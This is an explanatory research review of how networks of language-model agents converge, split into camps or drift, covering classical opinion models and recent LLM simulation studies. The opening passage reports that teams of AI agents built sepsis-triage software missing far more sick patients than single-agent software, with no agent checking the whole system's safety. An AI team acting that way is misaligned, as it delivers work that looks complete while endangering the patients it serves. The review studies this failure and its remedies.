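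The improvement did not last. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested five Claude models, of which Mythos Preview was the most capable. In one task, the agents write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software is supposed to catch 95% of cases and spend at most $1,000 per patient, which is impossible because even perfect software would have to spend about $1,445. The share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for software from teams of nine Mythos Preview agents than for software from one agent. The difference was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for two less capable models. On the news recommender, however, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, at 3 points.

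These teams reached a decision that a single agent would not have made, apparently without any agent being persuaded of it. A manager divided the work, each agent handled its own part, and often none of them checked whether the finished software missed sick patients. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. Srinivasan and colleagues estimate that differences in testing for, noticing and fixing such failures account for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task. That figure may be too high because the model that labeled these behaviors had access to each run's outcome. The same explanation also worked less well for the recommender. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of the whole system's safety and have the manager write down the safety requirements. Reviews and a group chat did not reliably help.

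### What testing one model at a time misses

Developers usually test a model by questioning it on its own. Such a test would show that GPT-4.1 answers against sacrificing people and that GPT-4o has no preference between "White" and "African", but neither result predicts what groups of these models do. Testing a small group may not be enough either, because GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African" look nearly impartial in a group of three but not in a group of a thousand.

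Thorough tests of a single model can still predict how a group will behave. To simulate thousands of agents with less compute, Flint and colleagues recorded how one model responds to every possible memory of up to five encounters. Each encounter has four possible outcomes, so there are 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 such memories. Simulations based on these responses closely matched runs with live agents. To predict the group's behavior this way, a tester would have had to test the model on all 1,365 memories, not just the empty one.

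This approach won't work for open discussion, because nobody can list every conversation that two agents might have. Testers can still show a single agent a sample of real group transcripts and compare its answers with those it gives without a transcript. For teams that divide up their work, there is no good substitute for testing the whole team, at the size and with the roles it will have in use.

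## When does a network of agents split into opposed camps?

A network of language-model agents can stay split into two opposed camps for a long time if the agents talk mostly to those who agree with them. When they mix freely, one side tends to take over. Camps could also persist if agents moved further from their opponents' views after hearing them, but the agents tested so far show little of this repulsion. Researchers worked out most of these possibilities for people decades ago, using models that represent an opinion as a number.

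### What the classical models predict

The oldest of the standard models is plain averaging, which the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974. In every round, each person replaces their opinion with a weighted average of the opinions they listen to, including their own:

xᵢ(t+1) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t)

Here xᵢ(t) is person i's opinion in round t, and wᵢⱼ is the weight person i gives to person j's opinion. Each person's weights add up to 1. If everyone gives some weight to their own opinion and can influence everyone else, directly or through other people, all opinions converge on one value. Two camps can last only if the members of each give no weight to opinions outside their camp.

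Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen added attachment to one's first opinion in 1990:

xᵢ(t+1) = λᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t) + (1 − λᵢ) xᵢ(0)

where λᵢ, between 0 and 1, is the person's openness to influence. Suppose two people start at −1 and +1, listen only to each other, and have λ = 0.5. They settle at −1/3 and +1/3. The disagreement lasts forever, but the gap has shrunk from 2 to 2/3. Camps in this model are what remains of a disagreement that existed at the start.

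In bounded-confidence models, people ignore anyone whose opinion is too far from their own, so whether a group splits can depend on how much difference its members tolerate. Guillaume Deffuant and colleagues published one version in 2000, and Rainer Hegselmann and Ulrich Krause another in 2002. Suppose four people start at −2, −1, +1 and +2, and in each round everyone moves to the average of all opinions within 1 point of their own, which is included in the average. After one round, the two on the left are at −1.5 and the two on the right are at +1.5, too far apart to ever influence each other. If the limit is 2 points instead, the two in the middle influence each other from the start, and all four people reach 0 after four rounds.

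In all three models, people only average opinions, so nobody can become more extreme than the most extreme person was at the start. People can become more extreme in models where they move away from those they dislike, or where like-minded people exchange arguments. Michael Mäs and Andreas Flache showed in 2013 that such exchanges can split a population even if nobody is repelled by anyone.

### A thousand agents that choose their partners

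In *Emergence of human-like polarization among large language model agents*, Piao, Lu and colleagues (2025) let 1,000 agents choose whom to talk to. *Nature Communications* published a revised version in October 2026 as *Emergence of polarization in networks of large language model agents*. The main runs used GPT-3.5, which was already an old model when the preprint appeared.

The agents have no biography or persona. The program only assigns each one an opinion on a five-step scale from left to right, with 40% starting neutral and few at either end. It also gives each agent some initial contacts. The agents then discuss one American political issue, and each round works as follows:

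1. An agent reads the opinion and reasons of one of its contacts and answers whether it would enjoy continuing to share its thoughts with that person. If it answers no, the program gives it a random new partner.
2. The agent writes about 50 words to persuade its partner, unless it prefers not to. It can contact the same partner again in the next round.
3. Each agent reads the messages from its contacts, picks one of the five opinions again, and writes new reasons for it.

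Opinions moved away from the starting distribution in fewer than ten rounds. The share of neutral agents fell from 40% to 22.5% on party preference, 0.4% on gun control and 5.1% on an abortion ban. These figures are the same in the preprint and the journal version. Agents moved from the middle to both sides, but more moved to the left. Piao and colleagues report similar results with GPT-4o, Llama 3 and ChatGLM, and the journal version adds DeepSeek-V3.

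The wording of the prompt may have encouraged agents to leave the neutral position. Agents had to say whether they had been persuaded to "decide your tendency", and the neutral option on party preference is to have no tendency, so a neutral agent could easily read this as a request to pick a side. But this wording would not explain why the agents divided between two sides.

To find out why the left-leaning camp was larger, the researchers paired agents that already held the same opinion and let one persuade the other. Right-leaning agents occasionally switched to the left after hearing an ally, while left-leaning agents never switched to the right. Coppolillo and colleagues found the same drift in their echo chambers. Some agents had also contradicted themselves. For example, a neutral agent declared strong support for the Democrats.

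Piao and colleagues then had agents check their own messages and opinions for consistency and try again if the check failed. The two camps still formed, now about equal in size. The researchers take this as evidence that the split comes from the agents' interaction and not from the model's political bias. That seems right about the camps' sizes. But agents that had changed their minds also had to reconsider whether the change was plausible, and agents that kept failing the check sat out that step. This makes opinions harder to change, much like the attachment to a first opinion in Friedkin and Johnsen's model, so the check itself could help preserve a camp.

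### Why the camps lasted

Partner choice seems to have kept the two camps apart. As the agents talked, the share of conversations within a camp rose to at least two and a half times its starting level, ending between 48.5% and 88.3% depending on the issue. When the researchers used a random or fixed network instead of the one the agents had built, a single camp came to dominate.

This result fits the experiments by De Marzo and colleagues, in which agents followed whatever majority they could see. In a well-mixed population, most agents see the same majority, so the larger side grows. In a population that has sorted itself into clusters, each agent's contacts mostly share its view, so an agent that follows its local majority keeps the view it has. Conformity can therefore unite a well-mixed population and keep a clustered one divided. Partner choice works like a mild form of bounded confidence,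 except that agents avoid their opponents rather than hearing and ignoring them.

The camps did not last in a fixed network, even though it also limits which agents an agent can hear from. This is probably because the program assigned initial opinions at random, so an agent's contacts were no more likely to agree with it than other agents were. A network probably has to sort agents by opinion to sustain a split.

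Piao and colleagues also found that agents became more extreme after hearing from allies who were more extreme than they were. The researchers call this an echo chamber effect. On a scale where neighboring opinions are one point apart, these agents shifted by about 0.72 points on party preference, 0.23 on gun control and 0.52 on abortion. These figures are the midpoints of the published confidence intervals.

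The numbers are large, but they don't show that agents with similar views amplify each other. An agent at +1 whose allies are at +2 would also move outward if it averaged their opinions with its own, as in DeGroot's model. A better test would use agents whose allies are exactly as extreme as they are. If those agents moved outward, averaging could not be the reason.

Opponents had a less consistent effect. Meeting them did not reliably make agents more moderate and sometimes seemed to make them more extreme, which is called a backfire effect in research on people. Only 7.4% to 10.2% of interactions were with opponents, and some of the averages come from as few as 22 interactions, which is too little evidence to claim that opponents push agents further away. The journal version describes both effects more cautiously than the preprint, as patterns "consistent with" those in people.

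All these comparisons are also hard to interpret because the agents chose their own contacts. An agent that was about to become more extreme may also have been more willing to keep talking to extreme allies. Ohagi avoided this problem by having the program decide who read whom. In his main English runs on AI rights, GPT-4 agents formed two large camps only in the stronger echo chamber. This is limited evidence that exposure causes the split.

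Arguments may also contribute to the split. In *Emergence of polarization in networks of large language model agents*, the agents that became more extreme had accumulated more reasons for their side, as Mäs and Flache's model predicts. However, each agent wrote its reasons in the same reply as its new opinion, so the extra reasons could have justified the more extreme opinion rather than caused it.

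Separating these influences requires changing one part of a simulation while leaving the rest alone. Sarangi, Puelma Touzel and colleagues argue in *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (2026) that most simulators make this difficult because they don't separate the prompt, the agents' memory and the rules for meeting. They built a system that lets researchers swap each part independently, and the formation of echo chambers was one of their three test cases. In a test of writing style, rewording the agents' instructions had a larger effect on how much the agents differed from one another than replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-4o.

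The question whether an agent would "enjoy" further conversation deserves the same treatment, because an agent told to look for useful criticism might keep very different contacts. In *Language-Grounded Co-evolution of Opinions and Ties*, Gu, Luo and colleagues also let language models decide both how to update opinions and how to rewire the network, so their framework could be used for this comparison.

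### Can a divided network come back together?

Piao and colleagues tried five ways to reduce polarization in a network that had already divided over party preference. Each ran from round 35 to round 40. They scored the results by the agents' average distance from the neutral point, on a scale from 0 to 2. Without any intervention, the average was about 1.3.

| Intervention | Fall in average distance from neutral | As a percentage |
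|---|---|---|
| Telling agents to be open-minded toward diverse opinions | 0.152 | 11.8% |
| Adding influencers that send everyone neutral messages | 0.114 | 8.8% |
| Pairing agents at random | 0.037 | about 3% |
| Letting agents hear only moderate opponents | 0.019 | about 2% |
| Telling agents to seek out partners with diverse opinions | 0.006 | less than 1% |

The decreases in points are again midpoints of published intervals, and the percentages for random pairing and for diverse partners are calculated from them. The two largest effects match the journal's figures of 11.8% and 8.8%.

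The score doesn't distinguish opposed camps from a population united at one extreme, so these percentages don't show whether splitting decreased. A fall of 11.8% means the agents' opinions became milder, but the two camps could be as separate as before.

Telling agents to be open to persuasion was the most effective intervention, which is unsurprising because it is close to telling them to change their answers. The weak effect of random pairing is more interesting, because one camp ended up dominant when the network was random from the start. Random pairing introduced after 35 rounds hardly changed any agent's opinion. Five rounds of it may have been too few, although opinions had first moved away from their starting distribution in fewer than ten. If the difference is real, mixing agents early matters much more than mixing them after camps have formed.

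The published significance tests can't settle this because they treat six consecutive rounds as six independent observations, although an agent's opinion in one round depends heavily on its opinion in the previous one. Repeating the whole simulation several times would show how much the results vary. *Emergence of polarization in networks of large language model agents* describes the intervention results as a source of hypotheses, which seems fair.

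Other attempts to fix a divided population of agents have also had limited success. *Scientists Created an Entire Social Network Where Every User Is a Bot* (Tangermann, 2025) reports that Petter Törnberg and Maik Larooij of the University of Amsterdam tried six changes to a simulated social media platform populated by GPT-4o agents, and that the best had modest effects. Showing posts in chronological order spread attention more evenly but brought extreme content to the top.

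### Agents as a magnet

In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) studied fixed networks, in which agents could not choose their partners. They simulated over 10,000 communities, usually with 32 agents and eight rounds of messages. In some communities, each agent played a persona based on a real survey participant and answered "agree" or "disagree" to a political statement, such as the claim that stricter gun laws would reduce violent crime. In others, agents chose between two answers to a mathematics problem.

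Every tie in these networks is either friendly or unfriendly. Each agent receives its messages in two lists, one from sources it "tends to agree with" and one from sources it tends to disagree with. This gives agents a reason to discount or even oppose some of their neighbors, which makes the experiment a good test of repulsion.

The mathematics comes from the Ising model of a magnet, in which each atom points up or down and tends to line up with its neighbors. Let sᵢ be +1 if agent i agrees with the statement and −1 if it disagrees. Jᵢⱼ is +1 for a friendly tie, −1 for an unfriendly one and 0 for no tie, and gᵢ is the agent's own leaning. The energy of the whole community is

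E(s) = −½ Σᵢ Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ − Σᵢ gᵢ sᵢ

The factor ½ corrects for the double sum counting every tie twice. If we ignore the agents' own leanings, each tie lowers the energy by 1 when friends agree or rivals disagree, and raises it by 1 otherwise. Agents tend to move toward lower energy, which means less social pressure.

Four agents who all know each other, A, B, C and D, have six ties between them. If all the ties are friendly, full agreement gives an energy of −6. If A and B then take one side and C and D the other, only two ties remain satisfied and the energy rises to +2. If the ties between the two pairs are unfriendly instead, the split has an energy of −6 and full agreement has +2. In this model, opposed camps are stable when the network consists of two groups of friends with rivalry between them.

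The energy leads to a rule for individual agents. Agent i feels a total pull of

fᵢ = Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ sⱼ + gᵢ

and the probability that it will agree with the statement in the next round is

P(sᵢ = +1) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2fᵢ/T))

T is a "social temperature" that measures how random the agents' choices are. If an agent has no leaning of its own and four friendly neighbors, three in favor and one against, the pull on it is 3 − 1 = 2. The agent sides with the majority with probability 1/(1 + e⁻⁴) = 0.98 at a temperature of 1, and 1/(1 + e⁻¹) = 0.73 at a temperature of 4.

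In the main text of their paper, El and colleagues write the rule more compactly by replacing 2/T with a single number β, the strength of social influence, and absorbing the same factor into the agent's leaning. The two cases then correspond to β = 2 and β = 0.5. Putting β = 1 into the compact form gives 0.88, so it matters which version a number refers to.

If the one neighbor that opposes the statement is unfriendly, its opposition counts in favor of the statement, and the pull rises from 2 to 4. At a temperature of 4, this raises the probability that the agent agrees from 0.73 to 0.88. This is the backfire effect, in which disagreement from an unfriendly neighbor strengthens an agent's view.

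The curve that De Marzo and colleagues fitted to their agents is a special case of this rule, in which each agent responds to the average opinion of the whole group. The general rule also accounts for which agents are connected and how.

### Attraction is stronger than repulsion

In the simple model, an unfriendly neighbor repels an agent as strongly as a friendly one attracts it. El and colleagues let the two weights differ, estimated them from the agents' actual changes of opinion, and found that real agents behave very differently from the model. The table shows the weights for political statements, calculated from the published coefficients. A negative weight means repulsion.

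| Model | Weight of a friendly neighbor | Weight of an unfriendly neighbor | Typical lopsidedness of committed communities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.00 | −0.47 | 0.375 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.76 | −0.01 | 0.600 |
| Gemma-3n-E4B | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.725 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.34 | 0.32 | 0.963 |

Agents were told in the prompt that they tended to disagree with certain neighbors. Only GPT-4o-mini agents clearly moved away from these unfriendly neighbors, and even they were drawn toward friends more than six times as strongly. Gemma and Llama agents moved slightly toward unfriendly neighbors. The researchers conclude that repulsion is too weak to hold two camps apart, which favors consensus. They add that camps can still last if the agents have strong personal leanings in opposite directions, much as in Friedkin and Johnsen's model.

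The last column gives the median absolute value of a community's average opinion, among communities whose members held fairly firm views. A value of 0 is an even split and 1 is unanimity. If all its members are fully committed, a community at 0.375 is divided about 69 to 31, while one at 0.963 is almost unanimous. The more a model's agents moved away from unfriendly neighbors, the more evenly its communities were divided. The order is nearly the same for mathematics problems. This pattern is what the theory predicts, but it comes from only four models, and both columns come from the same simulations, so it isn't independent confirmation.

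El and colleagues sort communities into three regimes. Most agents hold weak opinions in indifference, strong and opposed opinions in polarization (which here means opinion splitting), and strong opinions on the same side in consensus. The researchers set the boundaries separately for each model so that a third of all observations would fall into each regime, which makes the labels relative. For Llama on political statements, any committed community with an average opinion of up to 0.963 counts as polarized. A community of 32 fully committed agents with a single dissenter has an average of 0.94, so it would count as polarized. The proportion of polarized communities, one of the paper's headline results, therefore can't show how often agents split.

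The evidence that the agents' conviction grew is stronger. The researchers asked each agent for its vote five times per round and measured how consistent the votes were. Consistency rose over the eight rounds for every model and both kinds of question, and the share of communities in consensus rose steadily. But the agents' initial indifference comes partly from the study's design, because the researchers kept only the questions on which the models' answers varied most.

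The researchers' explanation is that the communities are "cold", meaning the agents' choices are not random enough to keep a community undecided, so small local agreements grow. A magnet loses its order above a critical temperature, where random motion overwhelms the pull of neighboring atoms. To find the equivalent temperature for agents, the researchers ran the fitted model at 41 temperatures and looked for the one at which the community's average opinion fluctuated most. The agents' actual temperature was below this critical value for every language model and type of question.

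### How well does the magnet model predict?

The fitted rule predicted an agent's next opinion with 75% to 86% accuracy on new questions, where guessing would give 50%. The score gives equal weight to agents that changed their minds and agents that didn't, so the rule could not do well just by predicting no change. When it predicted all eight rounds from the initial opinions, accuracy fell to between 61% and 77%. A simpler rule that used only the community's average opinion did worse, which shows that who an agent hears from matters.

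The rule also worked in a community of newer models, with 32 agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and 32 on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. It predicted an agent's next opinion on political statements with 81.9% accuracy. The results are therefore less likely to apply only to small or outdated models, but this test doesn't show whether attraction outweighs repulsion in the newer ones.

The outcome depends partly on chance. The researchers ran each community four times with the same personas, network and question, and the runs often ended differently. The network determined the result in one unusual case, where a community kept its initial majority in all four runs on a random network but switched to the other side in all four on a square grid.

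On mathematics problems, communities switched from a wrong majority to a right one more often than the reverse. The fitted weights suggest that this happened because friendly neighbors with the correct answer had more influence than those with the wrong one. In the debates studied by Wynn and colleagues, discussion more often made the groups less accurate. The difference may come from the instructions. Agents in the magnet experiments had to give a gut answer without working through the problem, so a neighbor's message could contain reasoning they had not done themselves.

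### Drift to the left and drift to the right

A whole network can also shift politically while it divides or unites, and the direction differed between the two main studies. GPT-3.5 agents in the experiment by Piao and colleagues drifted to the left. In three of the four models tested by El and colleagues, the share of communities with a right-leaning majority rose over eight rounds.

| Model | Right-leaning at the start | Right-leaning at the end |
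|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3n-E4B | 75% | 96% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 52% | 67% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30% | 37% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53% | slightly lower |

Gemma communities may just have followed their initial majority, which was already on the right. That can't explain the shift in GPT-4o-mini communities, which mostly started on the left but still moved right. A habit of answering "agree" can't explain the rightward shift either, because agreeing was the left-leaning answer to half of the statements and the right-leaning one to the other half.

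The two experiments differ in their models, topics and prompts, but the personas are probably the most important difference. An agent that has to speak for a particular person, with a party and a religion, has much more reason to stay away from the model's usual politics than an agent with only an assigned opinion. The evidence for the rightward drift also comes from only twelve statements, several of them about specific policies such as foreign aid and military bases, where the model's leaning may differ from its leaning on abortion or gun control. Running both experiments with the same personas and statements would show which of these differences matters.

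## Does the movement come from interaction, or from the model and the prompt?

Agents in a group can change their views even if they don't influence one another. The model may drift toward its prior leaning, follow a hint in the prompt, act out its persona, or recognize a famous experiment and reproduce the result described in its training data. Even the layout of a persona can change the outcome. Interaction may amplify any of these effects, so comparing opinions before and after a discussion isn't enough to establish why they changed.

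### Agents that move without talking

The simplest check is to rerun the experiment without the conversation. Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026) did this in *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, using groups of ten agents, each with a one-sentence persona and a starting view on electric car subsidies on a scale from −1 to +1. Over 20 rounds, the agents discussed the subsidies and rated six statements about them. In the control, they rated the same statements 20 times and could see their own earlier answers, but neither wrote nor read messages.

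The table shows the final spread of opinions (the standard deviation) for four of the six models. The spread started at 0.47. The control figures for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 are calculated from the published differences.

| Model | With discussion | Without discussion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.16 | 0.14 |

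The Opus 5 agents converged as much alone as they did in discussion, so their convergence can't be attributed to discussion. The GPT-4.1 agents drifted apart when alone, so the effect of discussion on them was larger than the fall from 0.47 to 0.34.

The control also casts doubt on an apparent case of group polarization. In another version, five agents had firm personas in favor of subsidies and five had firm personas against them. GPT-4.1's supporters moved from +0.67 to +0.91 during the discussion. But the GPT-4.1 agents as a whole ended further apart without discussion (a spread of 0.85) than with it (0.75), so the supporters might well have become more extreme anyway. There is good evidence that discussion influenced the Opus 5 agents. Every agent with a firm persona stayed on its side when alone, but only 60% did after a discussion.

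Each condition had only three to five runs. Agents in the control neither read nor wrote statements, so the comparison can't separate the effect of being persuaded by others from the effect of arguing one's own case.

### Where groups start and where they end

*When Is Emergent Consensus Real?* (Yang, 2026) proposes a test that compares many groups with different starting opinions. The researcher assigns the opinions at random, lets each group talk, and then fits a straight line that predicts a group's final mean opinion from its starting mean. The slope of the line shows how much the final mean depends on the starting mean. The bias is the average change in the mean.

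Suppose eight groups discuss two claims and rate them from 0 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true), and the members of each group end up in full agreement.

| Starting mean | Final mean, claim A | Final mean, claim B |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 22 | 12 |
| 40 | 39 | 12 |
| 60 | 61 | 15 |
| 80 | 80 | 17 |

For claim A, the slope is 0.98 and the bias is +0.5. The groups kept their starting means, as they would if the agents only averaged one another's opinions. For claim B, the slope is 0.09 and the bias is −36. All four groups ended near the same low value, almost regardless of their starting opinions. A researcher who measured only the spread would report consensus in both cases.

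Yang derives the test from a version of Friedkin and Johnsen's model with an added pull toward the model's prior leaning, p. If a group starts at a mean of m₀, its final mean is

m* = (1 − κ)m₀ + κp

where κ is the share of the result that comes from the prior leaning. The slope is therefore 1 − κ and the bias is κ(p − m₀), with m₀ averaged over the groups. For claim B, κ is 0.91, and a bias of −36 from an average start of 50 implies that p is about 10. The researcher can check this by asking the model about the claim on its own.

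In one such check, groups of Claude Opus 4.8 agents discussed whether the Earth is flat. The slope was −0.07, so the model's prior leaning should account for nearly all of the movement. The model answered about 2 when alone, and the average starting position was about 48, which predicts a bias of −46. The measured bias was −46.2.

In the model, interaction can also strengthen a prior leaning. If η is the pull toward the leaning in each round and γ is the weight an agent gives its neighbors, then κ = η/(1 − γ). With η = 0.1, raising γ from 0.2 to 0.8 raises κ from 0.125 to 0.5. Agents that give their neighbors more weight hold less firmly to their starting opinions, so the same small pull moves the group further. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* reports that small biases grew in this way when agents recommended investments or judged the work of other AI systems.

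Agents that ignore each other would also produce a slope of 1 and a bias of 0, so the researcher still has to check that opinions came closer together. The test can also miss a split in opinion, because a split can leave the mean unchanged. Group polarization would give a slope above 1. For example, if groups that started at 40 and 60 ended at 30 and 70, the slope would be 2. The formula assumes a fixed prior leaning, but the agents in the naming games of Flint and colleagues had preferences that changed with what was in their memory.

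### A famous consensus, tested again

Yang applied the test to a well-known 2023 result from Yun-Shiuan Chuang and colleagues. They had found that networks of agents tended to agree on the scientifically accurate view, and attributed this to an inherent bias toward accuracy. Opinions fragmented only when they prompted the agents to show confirmation bias, the tendency to favor information that fits one's existing view.

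The table gives the bias in Yang's groups for three of the six claims.

| Claim | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote work | +0.8 | −0.9 | +0.6 | −0.3 |
| Vaccines are harmful | −6.5 | −28.3 | −26.6 | −0.4 |
| The Earth is flat | −18.4 | −46.2 | −46.1 | −0.2 |

On debatable questions such as remote work, all four models kept the starting mean. Claude and GPT-5.5 groups rejected both false claims wherever they started, while Gemini groups kept their starting mean even on the claim that the Earth is flat. Yang concludes that Chuang and colleagues had combined two processes, averaging when claims are debatable and a pull toward the model's leaning when facts are settled, and that the pull depends on the model. He counts DeepSeek as averaging on vaccines, although its bias of −6.5 is clearly different from zero.

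The correct answer to the flat-Earth question is at the bottom of the scale, so the scale's limit might have distorted the result. Yang therefore also tested groups on facts with answers in the middle, such as the percentage of the Earth's surface covered by water (71%). Qwen groups reached the same answer whether they started at 15 or 90, which a limit at the bottom can't explain. DeepSeek and Gemini groups stayed close to where they started.

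These were new experiments with 2026 models, not a reanalysis of the original data, so they can't establish what caused the agreement in 2023. They do show that a pull toward accuracy isn't universal.

Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, ran a similar regression on eight small open models, using simulated populations of 10,000 agents based on the models' recorded responses. The slope was about zero for the two smallest Qwen models. Their agents became more confident in true claims and popular myths by similar amounts, so they were assenting to whatever they discussed. Llama 3.1 8B also had a slope near zero, but its agents became more confident in true claims and less confident in false ones. In real groups of 12 agents, rewiring the network changed final confidence in false claims by at most 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, while switching models changed it by up to 0.82.

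### Do agents push each other apart?

Yang paired an agent that held a strong opinion with a hostile neighbor. In all five models tested, the agent either moved toward the neighbor or kept its opinion. In networks of two communities with opposed opinions, the gap between the communities shrank to between 38% and 55% of its original size. When the prompt told agents to show confirmation bias, the gap persisted but barely grew, ending at 102% to 109% of its original size.

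Yang concludes that frontier models split only if something induces them to. That seems right if splitting means moving further apart, but an existing division can last without any inducement. His written discussions among six agents apparently had no instruction to resist other views, yet the DeepSeek, Gemini and Qwen groups ended with average spreads of 59 to 76 points out of 100, compared with 3.0 for Claude and 4.6 for GPT-5.5.

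DeepSeek agents had moved furthest toward a single neighbor's number, so a test with one pair can badly mispredict how a group behaves. The movement in those pair tests may not be social, because agents moved about as far toward an impersonal number as toward a neighbor's opinion. DeepSeek agents moved 47% of the way toward the neighbor's opinion and 50% toward the impersonal number, and Claude agents moved 11% and 9%.

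Dhayalkar's results appear to contradict the claim that agents don't repel each other, but most of the apparent repulsion is probably drift. Agents in his control also changed their answers without hearing from anyone. Depending on the model, 5% to 24% of opinion changes were away from the peer. Gemma 2 9B, the model with the highest figure, landed outside the range between its own opinion and the peer's in 38.0% of exchanges, but it did so against the direction of its own drift in only 4.9% of all exchanges.

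### A drift toward agreement

The debates about the ship of Theseus showed that some models drift toward agreeing with whatever statement is under discussion. *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* (Cau, Failla and Rossetti, 2026) tested whether this drift can overcome a majority. Agents in networks of 100 debated the claim that the ship remains the same. In the most unequal version, 90 agents strongly disagreed and 10 strongly agreed. The researchers also varied homophily, the tendency of agents with the same opinion to be connected.

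In the basic version, Llama 3.2 3B agents moved substantially toward agreement when all ties ran between the two camps. Conformity could explain this shift toward the minority's position. In such a network, the 90 opponents hear only from the 10 supporters, so agreement is the majority view among the agents each opponent hears from.

Stronger evidence comes from runs in which each agent also saw how opinions were distributed among its neighbors. Agreement became the dominant view even when ties did not depend on opinion. In that case, most agents' neighbors must have disagreed at first, so conformity alone would have favored disagreement.

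Gemma 3 4B's 90–10 split, by contrast, hardly changed in the basic version. When its agents could see their neighbors' opinions, the minority grew much larger only if every tie linked agents from opposite camps, as conformity would predict. The drift therefore depends on the model, and the study tested only two small models on a single statement. The prompt also described the option to ignore an argument as ignoring "your original opinion", which may have confused the agents.

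Conversations between models also tend to become more agreeable over time. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), a score for agreement with the previous message rose from 0.279 in the first turns to 0.688 around the twentieth, and the frequency of rebuttals fell by more than half. An experimenter who stops after three rounds may therefore find more disagreement than one who stops after twenty.

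### Roles that fail and layouts that matter

An assigned role doesn't always override the model's existing position. The agents in *Competing Influence in LLM Populations* (2026) had instructions to campaign for or against a claim. On contested claims, they followed their instructions in at least 76% of messages. But on a false claim about the MMR vaccine, 97% of messages from the agents assigned to support the claim argued that it was false. If such a population ends up rejecting the claim, that doesn't show that the opponents out-argued the supporters, because almost none of the supporters' messages defended it.

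Small changes in presentation can matter as much as the role. Ye, Cao and colleagues argued in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (May 2026) that researchers should vary such details before drawing conclusions, and should test most thoroughly when the results might guide policy. Their follow-up, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (October 2026), uses the same two simulations, so it isn't independent confirmation.

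One of these simulations is a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. The agents' persona described a strategic player who wants to maximize its payoff. Changing the persona's layout from a plain paragraph to a descriptive list reduced cooperation between two GPT-5.2 agents from 98.2% to 23.0%. Against opponents that followed fixed rules, the same change moved cooperation by only 27 points on average. Interaction between agents therefore made the layout's effect almost three times as large for GPT-5.2, but slightly smaller for DeepSeek V3.2.

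The other simulation is a social network in which agents choose whose posts to share or answer. Rewriting personas from bullet points into prose changed how strongly agents favored others with similar opinions. The change was 0.194 for GPT-5.2 and 0.002 for Claude Haiku 4.5, on a measure whose maximum is 1. How often agents were active mattered for all four models. The agents' opinions never changed in this simulation, so it shows only that the layout of personas affects who talks to whom, not whether layout affects polarization.

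### Models that recognize the experiment

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), an audit by Zhou and colleagues, found that 91.1% of studies broke at least one of six principles. The September 2026 version covers 576 studies from 350 papers. An earlier pilot review of 39 papers had put the figure at 89.7%. The table shows how many studies met each principle.

| Principle | All studies | Studies of polarization and echo chambers |
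|---|---|---|
| Agents have different profiles | 85% | 85% |
| Agents affect one another | 93% | 100% |
| Agents keep a memory | 84% | 95% |
| The prompt does not steer the result | 47% | 46% |
| Models do not recognize the experiment | 38% | 46% |
| Researchers compare the result with human data | 36% | 58% |

The audit's headline figure is less damning than it sounds, because the principles are for studies that use agents to learn about human society, and the audit exempts research on how groups of machines behave. Language models also did much of the judging, and the results depended heavily on which model was used. The share of prompts judged to avoid steering was 28% with GPT-5.6 and 73% with Gemini 3.7 Flash.

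Still, the prompt can clearly create a result. In one simulation of fake news, the original prompt told agents to show confirmation bias. When Zhou and colleagues removed that instruction, the share of agents that believed the news fell from 56% to 33%.

It may be harder to prevent agents from recognizing what an experiment is testing. Six frontier models identified the aim of an experiment from its instructions in 65.2% of cases. In one reproduction, agents in groups of three decided whether to be friends or enemies. A classic theory in psychology predicts "balanced" groups, in which a friend's friend is also a friend and an enemy's enemy is a friend. The original prompt listed everyone's relationships, and agents often named the theory in their reasoning. When agents had to infer the relationships from conversation, the share of balanced groups fell from 60.7% to 34.4%.

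The same kind of change weakened conformity. In the original version, a prompt reported how many peers had chosen each answer. When agents had to learn their peers' opinions from a round-table discussion, they changed their answers less often. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the setup no longer being obviously an experiment. But a majority is harder to notice in a conversation than in a tally, so the agents may just have had weaker evidence of what most peers thought.

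Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg have raised a broader objection, that such behavior can't be distinguished from recall of the training data. In the naming game, they argue, models recognize a coordination game and may have learned in training that such games end in agreement. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answer that every model they asked described a game against one opponent and gave the best strategy as repeating a word after a match. If agents rigidly followed that strategy, different pairs would settle on different words and the population would never agree. A small committed minority could also overturn an established word, which is hard to explain if agents are following a memorized script.

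This is a good defense of the naming game, because the training data doesn't indicate which of two arbitrary words should win. It is weaker for political discussion, because models are trained on a lot of text about echo chambers that divide people into left and right, and could reproduce that outcome from their training.

### Does spontaneous splitting survive?

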